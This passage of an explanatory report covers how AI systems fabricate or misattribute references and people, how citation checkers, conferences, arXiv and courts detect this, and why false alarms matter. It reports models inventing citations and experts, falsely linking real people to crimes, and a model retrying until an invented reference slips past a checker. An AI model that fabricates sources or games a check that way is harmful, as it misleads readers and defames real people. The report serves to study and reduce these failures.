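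A cataloguer would compare the same details. The dates and field make the chemist very unlikely. Martin Kellner fits the dates and works in a similar field, so those two details don't rule him out. The co-author shows that the right person is the ecologist, the only one who has published with an I. Brandt.

If the article had instead mentioned "M. Kellner's 1931 survey of ant nests", the right answer would be that no entry fits. A system that always takes the top-ranked candidate would probably choose the ecologist because the field matches, despite the wrong century.

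Works need the same care, especially those with short titles. In *Dreaming Up Authors*, Zhong, Yirga and colleagues (2026) searched Google for a paper by H. White called "Is this tragic or comic". The search reported 49.3 million results, although nobody had cited the paper.

### Choosing from a shortlist

The shortlist matters because models are poor at recalling who wrote what. Zhong and colleagues gave GPT-4o, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 the titles and years of 9,108 papers and asked for the authors. The error rate was the number of wrong and missing names as a share of all the names in either the true list or the model's. It was above 98% for rarely cited papers and below 37% for highly cited ones. A multiple-choice version of the test suggested that the models often had the information but couldn't recall it unaided.

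*Select, Don't Train* (Polat, Daza and colleagues, 2026) measured how well models choose among Wikipedia entries. For each name in nine sets of news, web and social-media texts, a search supplied up to 16 candidates with short descriptions, and the model picked one or answered "None of the candidates". When the search used BM25, a standard formula that ranks entries by the words they share with a query, GPT-5.4-mini reached an average F1 of 86.3. An earlier system, trained to both search and choose, scored 82.3. Using that system only for the search and GPT-5.4-mini for the choice raised the score to 88.5.

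A famous namesake caused more errors than obscurity did. With BM25 search, GPT-5.4-mini scored 97.8 on little-known entities with distinctive names, but 74.8 on entities that share a name with something better known. The search caused part of the difference, since it missed 16% of the entries with better-known namesakes. But the model also made mistakes when the right entry was on the shortlist. In several reports of football matches, it linked "England" to the country instead of the national team. It also linked a mention of the 1996 Asian Cup to the page about the competition in general, a mistake similar to confusing one edition of a book with another.

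A system can also fail at the first step, recognising that a word is a name. *Can Large Language Models Really Recognize Your Name?* (Pham, Kairouz and colleagues, 2025) tested this with about 12,000 real names that differ by one letter from the name of a place, organisation, mineral, syndrome or bacterium. Each was put into short passages that could describe either a person or a thing. Twelve models found 20–40% fewer of these names than they did popular American first names, and even the strongest models missed or misclassified up to 20%. Some misclassified the surname Adomite as a substance, perhaps because of the mineral adamite. The passages were deliberately ambiguous, so errors should be rarer in ordinary text. But a system never looks up a name it hasn't recognised, and the people it overlooks will mostly be those with unusual names.

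### When no entry fits

In the test by Polat and colleagues, the BM25 shortlist lacked the right entry for 9.6% of the names. GPT-5.4-mini answered "None of the candidates" in only 45% of those cases and otherwise chose a wrong entry. When it gave that answer, it was right 75% of the time. The trained search omitted the right entry for only 4.9% of names, but the model then answered "None of the candidates" in just 35% of those cases, probably because the remaining candidates resembled the right entry more closely.

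Every entity in that test had an entry in the register, even if the search missed it. Santini, van Erp and Alam (2026), in *It's All About the Confidence*, studied names that may have no entry. They used nineteenth- and twentieth-century texts in six languages and linked the names to Wikidata, the open database that accompanies Wikipedia. In one method, they used a prompt that had the model choose a candidate or decline. In the other, they first asked the model whether any candidate matched, and had it choose one only if it answered yes.

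| Texts | Names without an entry, all languages | F1, one prompt | F1, separate question first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newspapers, French | 43.4% | 0.593 | 0.647 |
| Newspapers, German | 43.4% | 0.488 | 0.556 |
| Commentaries on Greek classics, French | 2.4% | 0.635 | 0.570 |
| Commentaries on Greek classics, English | 2.4% | 0.496 | 0.470 |

With a single prompt, the models tended to choose an existing entry even when none was right. The separate question reduced this tendency, which helped with the newspapers. In the commentaries, where nearly every name had an entry, it mostly made the models reject correct entries. A designer therefore needs to know what share of the names in the texts the register covers before deciding how readily a system should decline to choose an entry.

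Language made a difference too. In Swedish newspapers, the model correctly identified only 18.4% of the names that had no entry and linked most of the others to the wrong entry. In the commentaries, most errors involved literary works and cultural objects. For example, the system could link the hero Odysseus to the *Odyssey*.

The answer key was sometimes wrong. Santini and colleagues examined 100 apparent errors and found that 18 were correct answers, mainly because the key marked a name as having no Wikidata entry when the name had one. Wikidata's editors probably added some of those entries after the texts were labelled.

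### Two professors called Davide Rossi

The University of Bologna has two associate professors called Davide Rossi, one in computer science and the other in electronics. Tuccari, Giammei and colleagues (2025), in *LEAD*, encountered both men when they tried to link Italy's official list of academics to author profiles in Scopus, a large bibliographic database. The two men share a name, rank, university and city, so none of these details could show which profile belonged to the electronics professor.

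The team compared the works cited in each profile with those cited by 271 electronics academics whose Scopus profiles were already known. These academics had cited 92.2% of the 2,393 works cited in one profile and 5.7% of the 470 cited in the other. A manual check confirmed that the first profile belonged to the electronics professor and the second to his namesake.

For a larger test, the team checked 606 difficult pairs by hand, each pairing an academic with a possible profile. About 65% were true matches. The team gave the language model, Llama 3.1 70B, the titles and keywords of each profile's papers. In the combined method, they used the model only for pairs with citation overlap below 15%, and also gave it the results of the citation and co-author analyses.

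| Method | Accepted matches that were right | True matches found | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared citations | 96.6% | 92.9% | 2 seconds |
| Language model | 97.7% | 89.8% | 90 minutes |
| Shared citations, then the model for doubtful pairs | 96.2% | 97.2% | 31 minutes |

Simply comparing citations found more true matches than the language model did, and took a tiny fraction of the time. The model was most useful where there was little to compare. One academic had two Scopus profiles, one with 14 papers and the other with one. The citation method rejected both because their overlaps were 3.9% and 1.7%, but the combined method correctly accepted them.

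Other systems use cruder rules. *RATE* (2026), which matches papers with suitable reviewers, prompts a language model to tell authors apart by institution. The model must treat records from the same university as one author and give the university priority over the department. This rule would merge the two Rossis, because only their departments distinguish them.

Co-authors, the kind of clue that identified Kellner, can also mislead. In *Beyond coauthorship* (2026), a study of transport research, two Claude models judged 372 doubtful pairs of author names. They gave the same answer for only 42% of the pairs, and that answer was usually "unsure". Both were at least 80% confident of a match for seven pairs, but they were wrong about one of them, Jeongheon Kim and Jaeik Kim, who are different people with co-authors in common.

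Even a correct link may lead to an inaccurate entry. *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026) cites a benchmark in which OpenAlex had an F1 score of about 0.82 for attributing papers to the right authors. Some of its author entries must therefore combine several people or cover only part of one person's work.

### Replacing a model's words with authorised terms

Authority files also contain subject headings, which give each topic one authorised term. Libraries have tested whether a model can suggest its own subject terms for a book, with software then replacing each one with the nearest authorised term.

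*SemEval-2025 Task 5* (D'Souza, Sadruddin and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition that used the catalogue of TIB, Germany's national library for science and technology. Systems read a title and abstract and suggested terms from a list of 204,739 subjects in the GND, the authority file that German-speaking libraries share. On average, the best system's first five suggestions included 49% of the terms librarians had assigned. Librarians also judged the suggestions for 122 records. For the team they rated highest, 74% of the first five terms were at least technically correct, but only 53% were also relevant.

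In *DNB-AI-Project at SemEval-2025 Task 5*, Kluge and Kähler (2025) of the German National Library had several language models write free keywords, which software then matched to the GND terms closest in meaning. The competition's list of terms contained topics but no named entities, such as countries. When a model wrote a country's name, the software matched it to an unrelated topic, because it picks the nearest term even when none fits. Requiring a minimum similarity did not prevent these errors.

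Kluge and Kähler solved this by adding 109,382 named entities from their library's catalogue to the list, matching keywords against the longer list, and then discarding the matches that the competition didn't allow. A country's name now matched the country and was discarded, instead of being matched to a wrong topic. A citation checker could similarly search a database that is wider than the collection it accepts citations from. It could then report that a paper is real but outside the collection, instead of forcing a match with the nearest paper in it.

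As with constrained decoding, a valid term can still be the wrong one. In *A Hybrid Framework for Subject Analysis* (2025), a small Llama model found 51% of the correct headings, which rose to 63% when its terms were replaced with Library of Congress headings. But the model suggested about 30 terms per book, and only 5% of them were correct after the replacement, up from 4%. In *Better Recommendations*, Tang and Jiang (2025) want software to look up each suggested heading in the Library of Congress's online service and a librarian to make the final choice. They cite an experiment with 30 theses in which only about half of ChatGPT's headings were both valid and specific enough.

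### Invented experts and borrowed histories

Within two months in 2026, a website called News-USA Today quoted five nonexistent experts from the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital rights group. In an article that Techdirt republished, Josh Richman of EFF writes that after EFF tried to contact the site, it quoted an executive director who doesn't exist either. The site never replied, so nobody outside it can be sure that a language model invented these people.

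One of the experts was "Sarah Chen". Plenty of real people have that name, so a search would seem to confirm that she exists. The best register for checking whether a Sarah Chen works at EFF is EFF's own staff list. It is tiny compared with Wikidata or Scopus, but it should be complete, so a missing name is strong evidence that she doesn't work there.

Mixing up real people can do much more harm. heise online's *ChatGPT turns man into murderer* recalls a court reporter whom a chatbot described as guilty of crimes he had covered. The chatbot made this mistake because his name had appeared beside those crimes in many articles.

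James Keene, a former FBI operative, accuses Google of a similar mistake. According to Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026), he alleges that Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, stated that he was serving a life sentence for murdering three women. One summary cited Wikipedia, but the complaint says that the Wikipedia article contained no such claim. The television series *Black Bird* dramatises how Keene tried to get a confession from a suspected serial killer in prison, so the software may have attributed the other man's sentence to him. Keene has not yet proved his claims, but in September 2026 a federal judge in Illinois allowed part of the case to proceed, and he filed an amended complaint in October.

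Other cases have left the law unsettled. The Canadian fiddler Ashley MacIsaac sued Google for $1.5 million in February 2026, alleging that an AI summary had falsely identified him as a sex offender. He ended the lawsuit in July, so no court ruled on where the false record came from (The Canadian Press, *Nova Scotia musician Ashley MacIsaac ends Google defamation lawsuit*, 2026; Powless, *Nova Scotia musician Ashley MacIsaac pulls Google defamation lawsuit*, 2026). A Munich court found that AI Overviews had falsely linked two publishers to scams. Google is contesting that ruling (So, *Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling*, 2026).

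In Norway, ChatGPT falsely told Arve Hjalmar Holmen that he had murdered two of his children. The story correctly gave his home town and the number and gender of his children (Irish Legal News, *GDPR complaint after ChatGPT accuses man of murdering children*). Those details would make the answer look like a successful match to anyone who checked them. The privacy group noyb (2025) complained to the Norwegian regulator that OpenAI had broken the European data protection rule that personal data must be accurate. The Irish regulator has led the case since June 2025, and it was still pending after 20 months, according to noyb's case page.

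### People outside every register

Holmen is a private individual, and most private individuals have no entry in any register that a chatbot could consult. Authority files cover people connected with publications, ORCID covers researchers who sign up, and Wikidata mostly covers people someone considered notable. Coverage is incomplete even among academics. Tuccari and colleagues searched Scopus for 39,812 Italian academics whose profile numbers were missing from the official list, and found no profile for 41% of them. Some of these academics may have had a profile under another city or another form of their name.

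To separate everyone who shares a name, a complete register would need birth dates, addresses, employers or relatives, details that could also help someone harass or impersonate them. Cataloguers already leave out living people's addresses and remove birth dates on request. People may also want search engines to stop connecting them with old events. *Google sued by Canada’s privacy watchdog over ‘right to be forgotten’* (Karadeglija, 2026) describes a lawsuit over articles about a criminal charge that was later dropped. The person involved reported losing job opportunities and being physically assaulted because of the articles.

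Without a register entry, there is also no obvious place to make a correction. In an earlier case about a wrong date of birth, OpenAI said it could not correct the data and could only block certain prompts, according to heise online. Blocking a name could stop the system from answering questions about other people with the same name.

If a person is in no register, the best a system can do is keep possible namesakes apart. When Neowin repeated the question about Holmen for *ChatGPT labels Norwegian man a child murderer, sparking complaint from Noyb*, ChatGPT's answer mentioned people called Arve Holmen with business interests in Norway and included a note that they might not be the same person. Similarly, cataloguers make no authority record when they can't tell several people apart.

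A system could also tie each fact to the document it came from, and combine facts from two documents only if something besides the name connects them. For a criminal conviction, where a wrong match does the most damage, it should require a detail that few namesakes would share, such as a date of birth or a case number. A home town would not be enough, since both Rossis are from Bologna. If the ecologist Marta Kellner were not in any register, the system could still refer to "the M. Kellner who counted ant nests with I. Brandt, according to a 2013 newspaper article". A reader could check that description against the article, and it would not attach anyone else's history to Kellner.

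## Checking references after they are written

Looking up one reference by hand takes a few minutes, but a large conference may receive several hundred thousand. Organisers and publishers have therefore begun to use software that looks up every reference and passes the doubtful ones to people. A writing tool can run the same kind of check before its user sees the answer.

### From a reference to a verdict

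Zhao, Tang and Qian (2026), in *Do Deployment Constraints Make LLMs Hallucinate Citations?*, describe a typical checker, which they built to test what four models cite closed-book. (This is Chen Zhao. Zhenyue Zhao led the audit of 111 million published references.) The checker takes four steps:

1. Split the reference into title, authors, venue, year and DOI.
2. Look up the DOI in Crossref, if there is one. Then search Crossref and Semantic Scholar for the title, keeping up to five results from each.
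3. Give each record a score between 0 and 1 for how well it matches the reference.
4. Take the best score. At 0.85 or more, the verdict is "existing". From 0.60 up to 0.85 it is "unresolved", and below 0.60, or with no record at all, it is "fabricated".

References that the software can't split into fields also count as unresolved. The score is a weighted sum:

score = 0.60 × title + 0.20 × authors + 0.15 × year + 0.05 × venue

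Each part runs from 0 to 1. The year scores 1 if it is exact, 0.5 if it is off by one year, and 0 otherwise. Titles have the most weight because they distinguish papers best.

The table applies the formula to the invented example of Kellner and Brandt's 2014 article on seed dispersal. It assumes that the record closest to the article they never wrote is the real 2014 article, which has the same journal and a title similarity of 0.5.

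| Reference | Title | Authors | Year | Venue | Score | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The 2014 article, correct | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 | Existing |
| The 2014 article with an invented third author | 1 | 0.67 | 1 | 1 | 0.93 | Existing |
| The 2014 article with entirely wrong authors | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.80 | Unresolved |
| The article they never wrote, dated 2016 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.55 | Fabricated |
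| The article they never wrote, dated 2015 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.63 | Unresolved |
| Kellner's 2011 article, cited by mistake | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 | Existing |

A reference can still pass with one invented co-author. For the article that doesn't exist, changing the year by one changes the verdict from "fabricated" to "unresolved". The DOI helps to find a record but doesn't count toward the score, so an otherwise correct reference with another paper's DOI would also pass.

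The AtomGPT checker from Neralla and colleagues uses similar weights: 60% for the title, 25% for the authors and 15% for the journal. When they tested it on 100 confirmed fabricated references from NeurIPS papers, it labeled 66 "likely hallucinated", 28 "partial" and 6 "verified". The 28 "partial" references averaged 93.6 out of 100 for title similarity but only 8.1 for author similarity, so a check of titles alone would have accepted most of them.

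If a reference lists no authors, AtomGPT uses the title's score in their place. An invented reference with a familiar title can therefore pass if it omits the authors, but it would score at most 75, below the threshold of 80, if it listed entirely wrong ones. The language model that splits references into fields may split them differently on another run, which sometimes changes the verdict. If Semantic Scholar is overloaded and returns nothing, the reference scores zero, just as it would if a completed search found no match. A checker should report these two outcomes separately.

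### Why a checker needs a third verdict

To test their checker, Chen Zhao and colleagues took 100 of its verdicts and looked up the references by hand in Google Scholar and DBLP:

| Checker's verdict | Real | Still unclear | Fabricated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing (32) | 31 | 1 | 0 |
| Unresolved (35) | 4 | 15 | 16 |
| Fabricated (33) | 2 | 2 | 29 |

The hand check confirmed 97% of the "existing" verdicts, 88% of the "fabricated" ones and 43% of the "unresolved" ones. The last figure is low because a person could settle 20 of the 35 unresolved cases, finding 16 fabricated and four real. Calling all 35 either real or fabricated would still have worked poorly, because it would have accepted the 16 fabrications or rejected the four real works, and given a verdict on 15 references that even a person couldn't settle.

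Across 17,443 references, the unresolved group made up between 36% and 61% for each combination of model and prompt. Its size depends partly on how much information the references contain. Models instructed not to claim access to their training documents supplied fewer DOIs, and some of their references moved from "existing" to "unresolved". A limit on publication years had a much larger effect. It cut the share of Claude Sonnet's references that the checker could confirm from 38.1% to 11.9%, although nearly all the references had a year within the limit. A program that checked only whether the references followed the instructions would have missed this drop.

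Naser also had a middle verdict, "probable", for references that scored between 65 and 79 out of 100. The main fabrication rates count these references as hallucinated, and they make up 58.3% of all references counted that way. A model with web search checked 75 of them and found that 71 were real. Lowering the threshold to 65 reduces Claude Haiku 4.5's fabrication rate from 56.8% to 22.8%, but GPT-5-mini's only from 11.4% to 9.3%. Much of the apparent gap between these models therefore comes from real works with inaccurate details.

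Checking a more complete register may settle an unresolved reference better than doing more searches. Retraction Watch reports that when a colleague couldn't find two articles cited in a paper, Jessica Waite, a hospital librarian in England, opened the journal issues in which they should have appeared and found different articles there. An issue's table of contents is a complete register of that issue, so a missing article is close to proof of an error. Waite then searched for the rest of the paper's references, and 12 of the 14 didn't exist. Software could check tables of contents in the same way whenever a reference gives a volume and page number.

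### Why most flags can be wrong

Even an accurate checker produces mostly false alarms when few references are fabricated. Suppose that 1% of 1,000 references are fabricated, and that a checker catches 95% of fabrications but also flags 3% of real references:

- Of the 10 fabricated references, it flags 9.5 on average.
- Of the 990 real references, it flags 29.7.
- It therefore raises about 39 flags, and some 24% of them are right.

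Zhenyue Zhao's team estimated a rate of 0.39% for arXiv in 2025. At that rate, only 11% of the flags would be right.

If the checker caught all ten fabrications, the share of correct flags would rise only from 24% to 25%. Halving the false alarms to 1.5% of real references would raise it to 39%.

A whole paper is more likely to be wrongly flagged than a single reference. If errors are independent, a paper with 40 genuine references has a 70% chance of at least one false flag, so a conference that rejected every flagged paper would reject most of its honest authors.

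### Comparing checkers on HALLMARK

The rate of false alarms therefore matters a great deal when choosing a checker, and it varies widely. *HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) contains 2,526 BibTeX references. The 1,036 valid ones are mostly papers from five machine-learning conferences between 2021 and 2023. Each of the others contains one of 14 kinds of error, from DOIs that lead nowhere to titles with one or two words changed. Most of the errors are artificial, but 108 of the references come from published papers.

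The table gives results for the 1,119 references in the main public set. The last column is calculated from the other two and assumes that 2% of references are bad, the rate that Kim and colleagues consider realistic for a conference.

| Checker | Bad references caught | Valid references flagged | Flags that would be right |
|---|---|---|---|
| DOI lookup only | 21.8% | 4.3% | 9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, from memory | 47.6% | 5.0% | 16% |
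| Claude Sonnet 4.6, from memory | 91.6% | 16.1% | 10% |
| GPT-5.1, from memory | 83.7% | 41.1% | 4% |
| GPT-5.1 with three databases | 96.7% | 47.8% | 4% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, from memory | 91.1% | 70.2% | 3% |
| bibtex-updater, a rule-based program | 82.0% | 5.1% | 25% |
| bibtex-updater, then Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.0% | 3.7% | 35% |

Giving GPT-5.1 access to three databases made it catch more errors but also raise more false alarms. It tended to flag a reference as soon as one database had no match, although each database lacks many real papers. Claude Sonnet 4.6 behaved similarly when it could choose to consult bibtex-updater, and its false-alarm rate more than tripled. Kim and colleagues recommend flagging a reference only if no source lists it or a record contradicts it.

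Their two-stage system has the best results in the table. The rule-based program settles the clear cases and passes only the uncertain ones to a language model, which can look things up. But the same team developed bibtex-updater alongside the benchmark, so they treat these scores as an upper bound.

Many models struggle with recent papers. GPT-5.1 wrongly flagged 75.9% of valid papers from 2024 and 2025, apparently because it treats unfamiliar works as suspicious. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7 did about as well on these papers as on older ones, but their training data is more recent and may have included the records. Nearly all the models were weakest at detecting swapped authors and slightly altered titles, which requires exact knowledge of the real record.

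A conference can't assume that a checker will behave as it did in an earlier test. Opus 4.7 flagged 7.2% of valid references in May 2026 and 15.4% in September. In a smaller test with four models, changing only the wording of the prompt moved a model's false-alarm rate by 10 to 37 percentage points.

HALLMARK's references are neatly formatted and mostly from one field, so results on them show little about how a checker would handle books, reports or an untidy reference list. The rankings also depend on what counts as a hallucination. In four of the 14 error types, the reference cites a real work but gets details wrong. If flags on those references count as false accusations, bibtex-updater alone ranks above the two-stage system.

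### What CiteAudit adds

*CiteAudit* (Shi, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested checkers on both artificial references and references from actual manuscripts. The generated set has 3,586 real references and 2,500 altered ones. The real-world set has 2,889 correct references and 467 with naturally occurring errors.

| Checker | Generated set: errors caught | Generated set: real references flagged | Real-world set: errors caught | Real-world set: real references flagged |
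|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 91.4% | 0% | 78.4% | 47.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 99.0% | 93.8% | 74.7% | 26.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 75.2% | 14.2% | 75.2% | 14.3% |
| GPTZero | 72.4% | 17.4% | 72.4% | 47.0% |
| The team's own system | 97.1% | 3.8% | 95.1% | 5.2% |

GPTZero, a commercial checker, caught the same share of errors in the generated and real-world sets. Shi and colleagues take this as evidence that the artificial errors resemble natural ones, but the comparison leaves out the real references. GPT-5.2 wrongly flagged none of those in the generated set but nearly half of those in the real-world set. The real references in the generated set came from official BibTeX entries, which are probably easier to match than what authors type into a manuscript. The real-world figures are therefore the relevant ones for an editor choosing a checker.

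The team's own system ranks first overall in both tests. It starts by comparing the reference with those it has already verified, and accepts it if the similarity is above 0.92. A reference with one word changed in the title might therefore be accepted without a search. If there is no such match, the system searches the web, then scholarly databases if necessary, and has a language model compare what it finds with the reference.

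CiteAudit allows only two verdicts. A reference is "fake" if the system finds no record of it or if any important detail is wrong, so the label covers both invented works and real works cited with the wrong venue. In the real-world set, 14% of references had errors, far more than in most papers, and 75% of the system's flags were right. If only 1% of references were bad and the system's error rates stayed the same, about 16% of its flags would be right.

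### Screening at conferences and arXiv

Machine-learning conferences were early users of automated checks. In late 2025, GPTZero scanned 300 papers under review for the 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) and published one confirmed hallucination from each of 50 papers. Reviewers had given some of these papers an average rating of 8 out of 10. Edward Tian of GPTZero told Fortune (2026) that ICLR then hired the company to check submissions.

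*A Retrospective on the ICLR 2026 Review Process* (ICLR, 2026) describes how the conference screened references. Software extracted the references from each of 19,525 submissions and looked for them in several databases and on the web. The organisers report a "significant false positive rate" and give the example of a non-English title that the citing authors had translated into English. Area chairs, who oversee the reviews of a group of papers, therefore examined the flagged references. The programme chairs then checked every one, and at least three people looked at each flagged paper. The programme chairs rejected papers with confirmed hallucinations, and the authors could appeal.

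*Zero-Cost Detection of Fabricated Citations* (Ali and Elawady, 2026), citing Naddaf and Quill, reports that GPTZero flagged 9,000 of about 700,000 references in ICLR submissions for manual checking. ICLR probably meant that a large share of the flags were false, but even if all of them were, GPTZero flagged only about 1.3% of the real references. That is far below its 47% on CiteAudit's real-world references, possibly because the 9,000 include only the most serious warnings.

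GPTZero also audited the 4,841 papers that NeurIPS accepted for 2025, as Shmatko, Adam and colleagues report in *GPTZero finds 100 new hallucinations in NeurIPS 2025 accepted papers*. Someone at the company confirmed each of the 100 hallucinated references by hand. They came from 53 papers, or 1.1% of those accepted, each of which had already passed three to five reviewers. The true number is probably higher, since nobody looked by hand for hallucinated references that the software missed.

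The audit started an argument about penalties. Jessica (2026), in *Machine learning research is not serious research*, lists the options under discussion: retract the papers, let the authors correct them, or reject such papers in future. NeurIPS and ICLR both regard hallucinated citations as grounds for rejection or retraction, according to The Decoder's *Over 100 fake citations slip through peer review at top AI conference*. Since then, the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL) and arXiv have also taken a strict line:

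| | What leads to a penalty | How cases come to light | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICLR 2026 | A non-existent work, or egregiously wrong details | Automated check, then at least three people | Rejection, with an appeal |
| ACL 2026 | A non-existent work | Reviewers, and an automated check that experts confirm | Rejection, even after acceptance |
| arXiv | Clear evidence that authors did not check AI output | Detection software, moderators and readers' complaints | Suspension for a year |

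ACL rejected more than 100 papers it had already accepted, after it found references to works that don't exist in a final check of the papers. Its rule applies whether a person or a model invented the reference. Authors may resubmit their papers through the normal process.

An author suspended from arXiv can ask to return after a year. Steinn Sigurðsson, arXiv's scientific director, explains in CERN Courier (2026), *arXiv’s one-strike rule on AI*, that some returning authors must submit only work that has passed peer review elsewhere, usually until arXiv has received three such papers. All co-authors normally share responsibility, but if a paper came from a collaboration of thousands, arXiv would let the collaboration identify and punish whoever posted it without clearance.

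Research integrity experts quoted in Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026) welcome arXiv's policy but doubt that anyone can enforce it at arXiv's scale. *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026) reports that arXiv received 40,363 submissions in September 2026, almost twice as many as two years earlier. At about 44 references per paper, the average in Zhenyue Zhao's audit, a checker that wrongly flagged 3% of real references would raise more than 50,000 false alarms a month. Requiring "incontrovertible evidence", the phrase Sigurðsson uses, protects honest authors from these errors, but it also means that many unresolved references will have no consequences.

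### Why court filings need a different register

Court decisions have no DOIs, and Crossref does not collect them, so a checker built for scientific papers would report most genuine cases as missing. American lawyers identify a published case by where it is printed. The citation 347 U.S. 483, for example, refers to page 483 in volume 347 of the *United States Reports*, where *Brown v. Board of Education* begins.

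A weighted score is a poor way to check a case citation, because many cases have names like *Smith v. United States* and one wrong digit in the volume or page number leads to a different case. A legal checker should look up the numbers exactly, then compare the names, court and year with the record it finds. CourtListener, a free database run by the non-profit Free Law Project, offers this kind of lookup. It can return more than one case, because two short decisions may begin on the same page.

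*Mata v. Avianca*, a lawsuit filed in New York in 2022, shows why the comparison is necessary. A 2023 brief written with ChatGPT cited *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines* at page 1339 of volume 925 of the *Federal Reporter*. That page exists, but it belongs to another case. The judge also asked the clerk of the appeals court that had supposedly decided *Varghese*, and the clerk found no case since 2010 with a party of that name. A court's list of its own cases, like a journal's table of contents, is complete within its narrow scope. Public databases are less complete because many decisions never appear in a printed series, so a failed search there should produce an "unresolved" verdict.

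A legal register also has to record what happened to a case later. A lawyer misleads the court by citing a real decision as current law after a higher court has overruled it.

Lawyers bear most of the responsibility for checking. Rule 11 of the US Federal Rules of Civil Procedure makes whoever signs a filing responsible for it, and the judge in *Mata* used it to fine two lawyers and their firm $5,000. Some judges have since required lawyers to certify that a person has checked any text written by AI.

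### Checking before the user sees the reference

Kim and colleagues point out that a flag on a submitted paper is an accusation against a named author. In a writing tool, a false flag leads only to another search or the loss of one usable reference. Flags in a writing tool are also more likely to be right, because fabrications are more common in a model's raw output than in finished papers. If 10% of 1,000 references are fabricated, the checker that catches 95% of fabrications and wrongly flags 3% of real references raises 122 flags, and 78% of them are right.

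The user is still present at this stage too, so if the check finds both of Kellner's articles, the tool can ask which one the user means. A conference can't ask until after it has flagged the paper. Based on existing research and his own test of 100 references, Tay reports that search tools almost never invent references when they retrieve real papers and verify every citation with code. The remaining errors are mostly details copied from a faulty index and real papers cited for claims they don't support.

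Checking before output can fail if the model may keep trying until a reference passes. Suppose it knows no suitable work and invents a new one each time. A checker that misses 5% of fabrications will accept at least one of ten independent attempts 40% of the time. The fabrications that pass will tend to be those most similar to real works. The tool should therefore limit attempts and then return a no-match outcome.

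Naser proposes two rules for screening references without consulting a register. Each relies on inventions varying more than real references do:

| Rule | References that pass: share found in a register | References that fail: share found in a register |
|---|---|---|
| At least three models name the same work | 95.6% | 16.5% if only one model names it |
| One model names the work in at least two of three runs | 88.9% | 28.6% |

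Of the works that exactly two models named, 87.4% were in a register. The three-model rule filters better, but it requires querying several models, and their agreement is weaker evidence if they are closely related. The reference lists of GPT-5-mini and GPT-5-nano overlapped by 54%, compared with 15–25% for most pairs.

Both rules favour famous works because models recall them consistently. At least a sixth of the works that only one model named were real, and the true share is probably higher because Naser's strict threshold rejected many real works. Someone looking for an obscure source would lose some of the most useful results. A journal can't apply either rule to a finished paper because it doesn't have the original prompt.

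Naser also trained a program to recognise invented references from their text alone. Invented references tend to list fewer authors, and only 5% include "et al.", compared with 22% of verified ones. When the program compared an invented reference with a real one, both from a model left out of its training data, it rated the invented one as more suspicious 83% of the time on average, but only 67% of the time when the references came from Kimi K2.5. The program could help people choose which references to look up first, but it makes too many errors to settle whether a reference is real.

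Checks at submission are still necessary, because they cover references from every source, including careless authors, paper mills and chatbots with no checks of their own.

### Errors that an existence check misses

A misidentified or unsupported reference would probably pass every checker described here, as would a fake paper that the register lists. Ali and Elawady, who teach computing, suggest that examiners check that every reference in a dissertation exists and has correct details, then read the sources for a sample of the dissertation's main claims. In a small pilot of the first two steps, they mixed 20 bad references with 80 genuine ones. Claude Sonnet 5 flagged all ten non-existent works, and Gemini Flash 3.5 flagged all but one, whose title resembled a real publication. Ali and Elawady do not report how many genuine references the models wrongly flagged, and they did not test the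 reading step.

References that pass an existence check may still not support a paper's claims. Marie Atallah, who wrote the paper that Jessica Waite investigated, told Retraction Watch that she had accidentally submitted a draft with false references. She sent a corrected list, but reporters could verify only four of its 21 sources. She then sent a third list, and all 25 works on it appeared to be real. Atallah said that she had changed only the references, not the article's claims. Only someone who read the 25 works could tell whether they support those claims.

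## Guaranteeing existence by design or relying on training

A tool can look up each reference before the user sees it. If the lookup fails, the tool can warn the model, which may ignore the warning, or prevent the system from presenting the reference as real. The second option makes it a design rule that any reference presented as real must resolve to an entry in a register. Without that rule, whether the references the system presents exist depends on what the model learned in training and how it handles its search results.

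### What the rule promises

A system presents a reference as real when it lists it in a bibliography, and also when it writes a sentence like "Kellner and Brandt showed in 2016 that ants carry seeds above the tree line". Giving a title with a clear label that nobody has confirmed it doesn't count, so the system can still pass on an uncertain lead.

A reference resolves only if software has found its entry in a register. The model's statement that it looked the work up doesn't count, because a model can write that without searching. The system should also record which register it used and when, since no register is complete.

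The rule would exclude the nonexistent 2016 article attributed to Kellner and Brandt. Like any existence check, it would still allow misidentified and unsupported references, and any fake paper that a register lists.

### The case for looking it up

Most questions people ask a chatbot have no official list of right answers, but whether a published work exists can often be checked against one. *PackMonitor* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) makes this argument about software packages. Their valid names form a finite list, so a program can always decide whether a name is on it. Training can only reduce how often a model invents references. If a chatbot wrote a million references a day and invented one in a thousand, it would still produce 1,000 fabrications a day.

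Training also helps least with obscure works. Models recall these poorly, whether because of the singleton-rate bound or limited capacity, but an obscure article is as easy to look up as a famous one if the register contains both.

Rewards are another problem, because a rater who never opens the sources can't prefer a real reference to an invented one. In Naboulsi's experiments, a simple automatic judge of this kind favoured answers with more citations. Human raters may behave better. Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026), in *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, analysed 12,249 cases in which researchers chose between two answers to a scientific question and could open the cited sources. When an answer's lead in number of citations grew by one standard deviation, its chance of being chosen fell by 3.5 percentage points. The same increase in the variety of its sources raised that chance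 by 1.8 points.

Four language models judged the same pairs without access to the sources. For these judges, the same increase in variety raised an answer's chance of being preferred by 5 to 8 points, but they disagreed about the effect of the number of citations. So raters don't always reward extra references. However, the systems that wrote these answers had real papers to cite, so we can't tell from the data whether either group of judges would have noticed an invented one.

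Search alone doesn't remove a model's incentive to guess. Kalai and colleagues point out that right-or-wrong grading still rewards a guess whenever the search doesn't settle the answer.

### The case for training, and some replies

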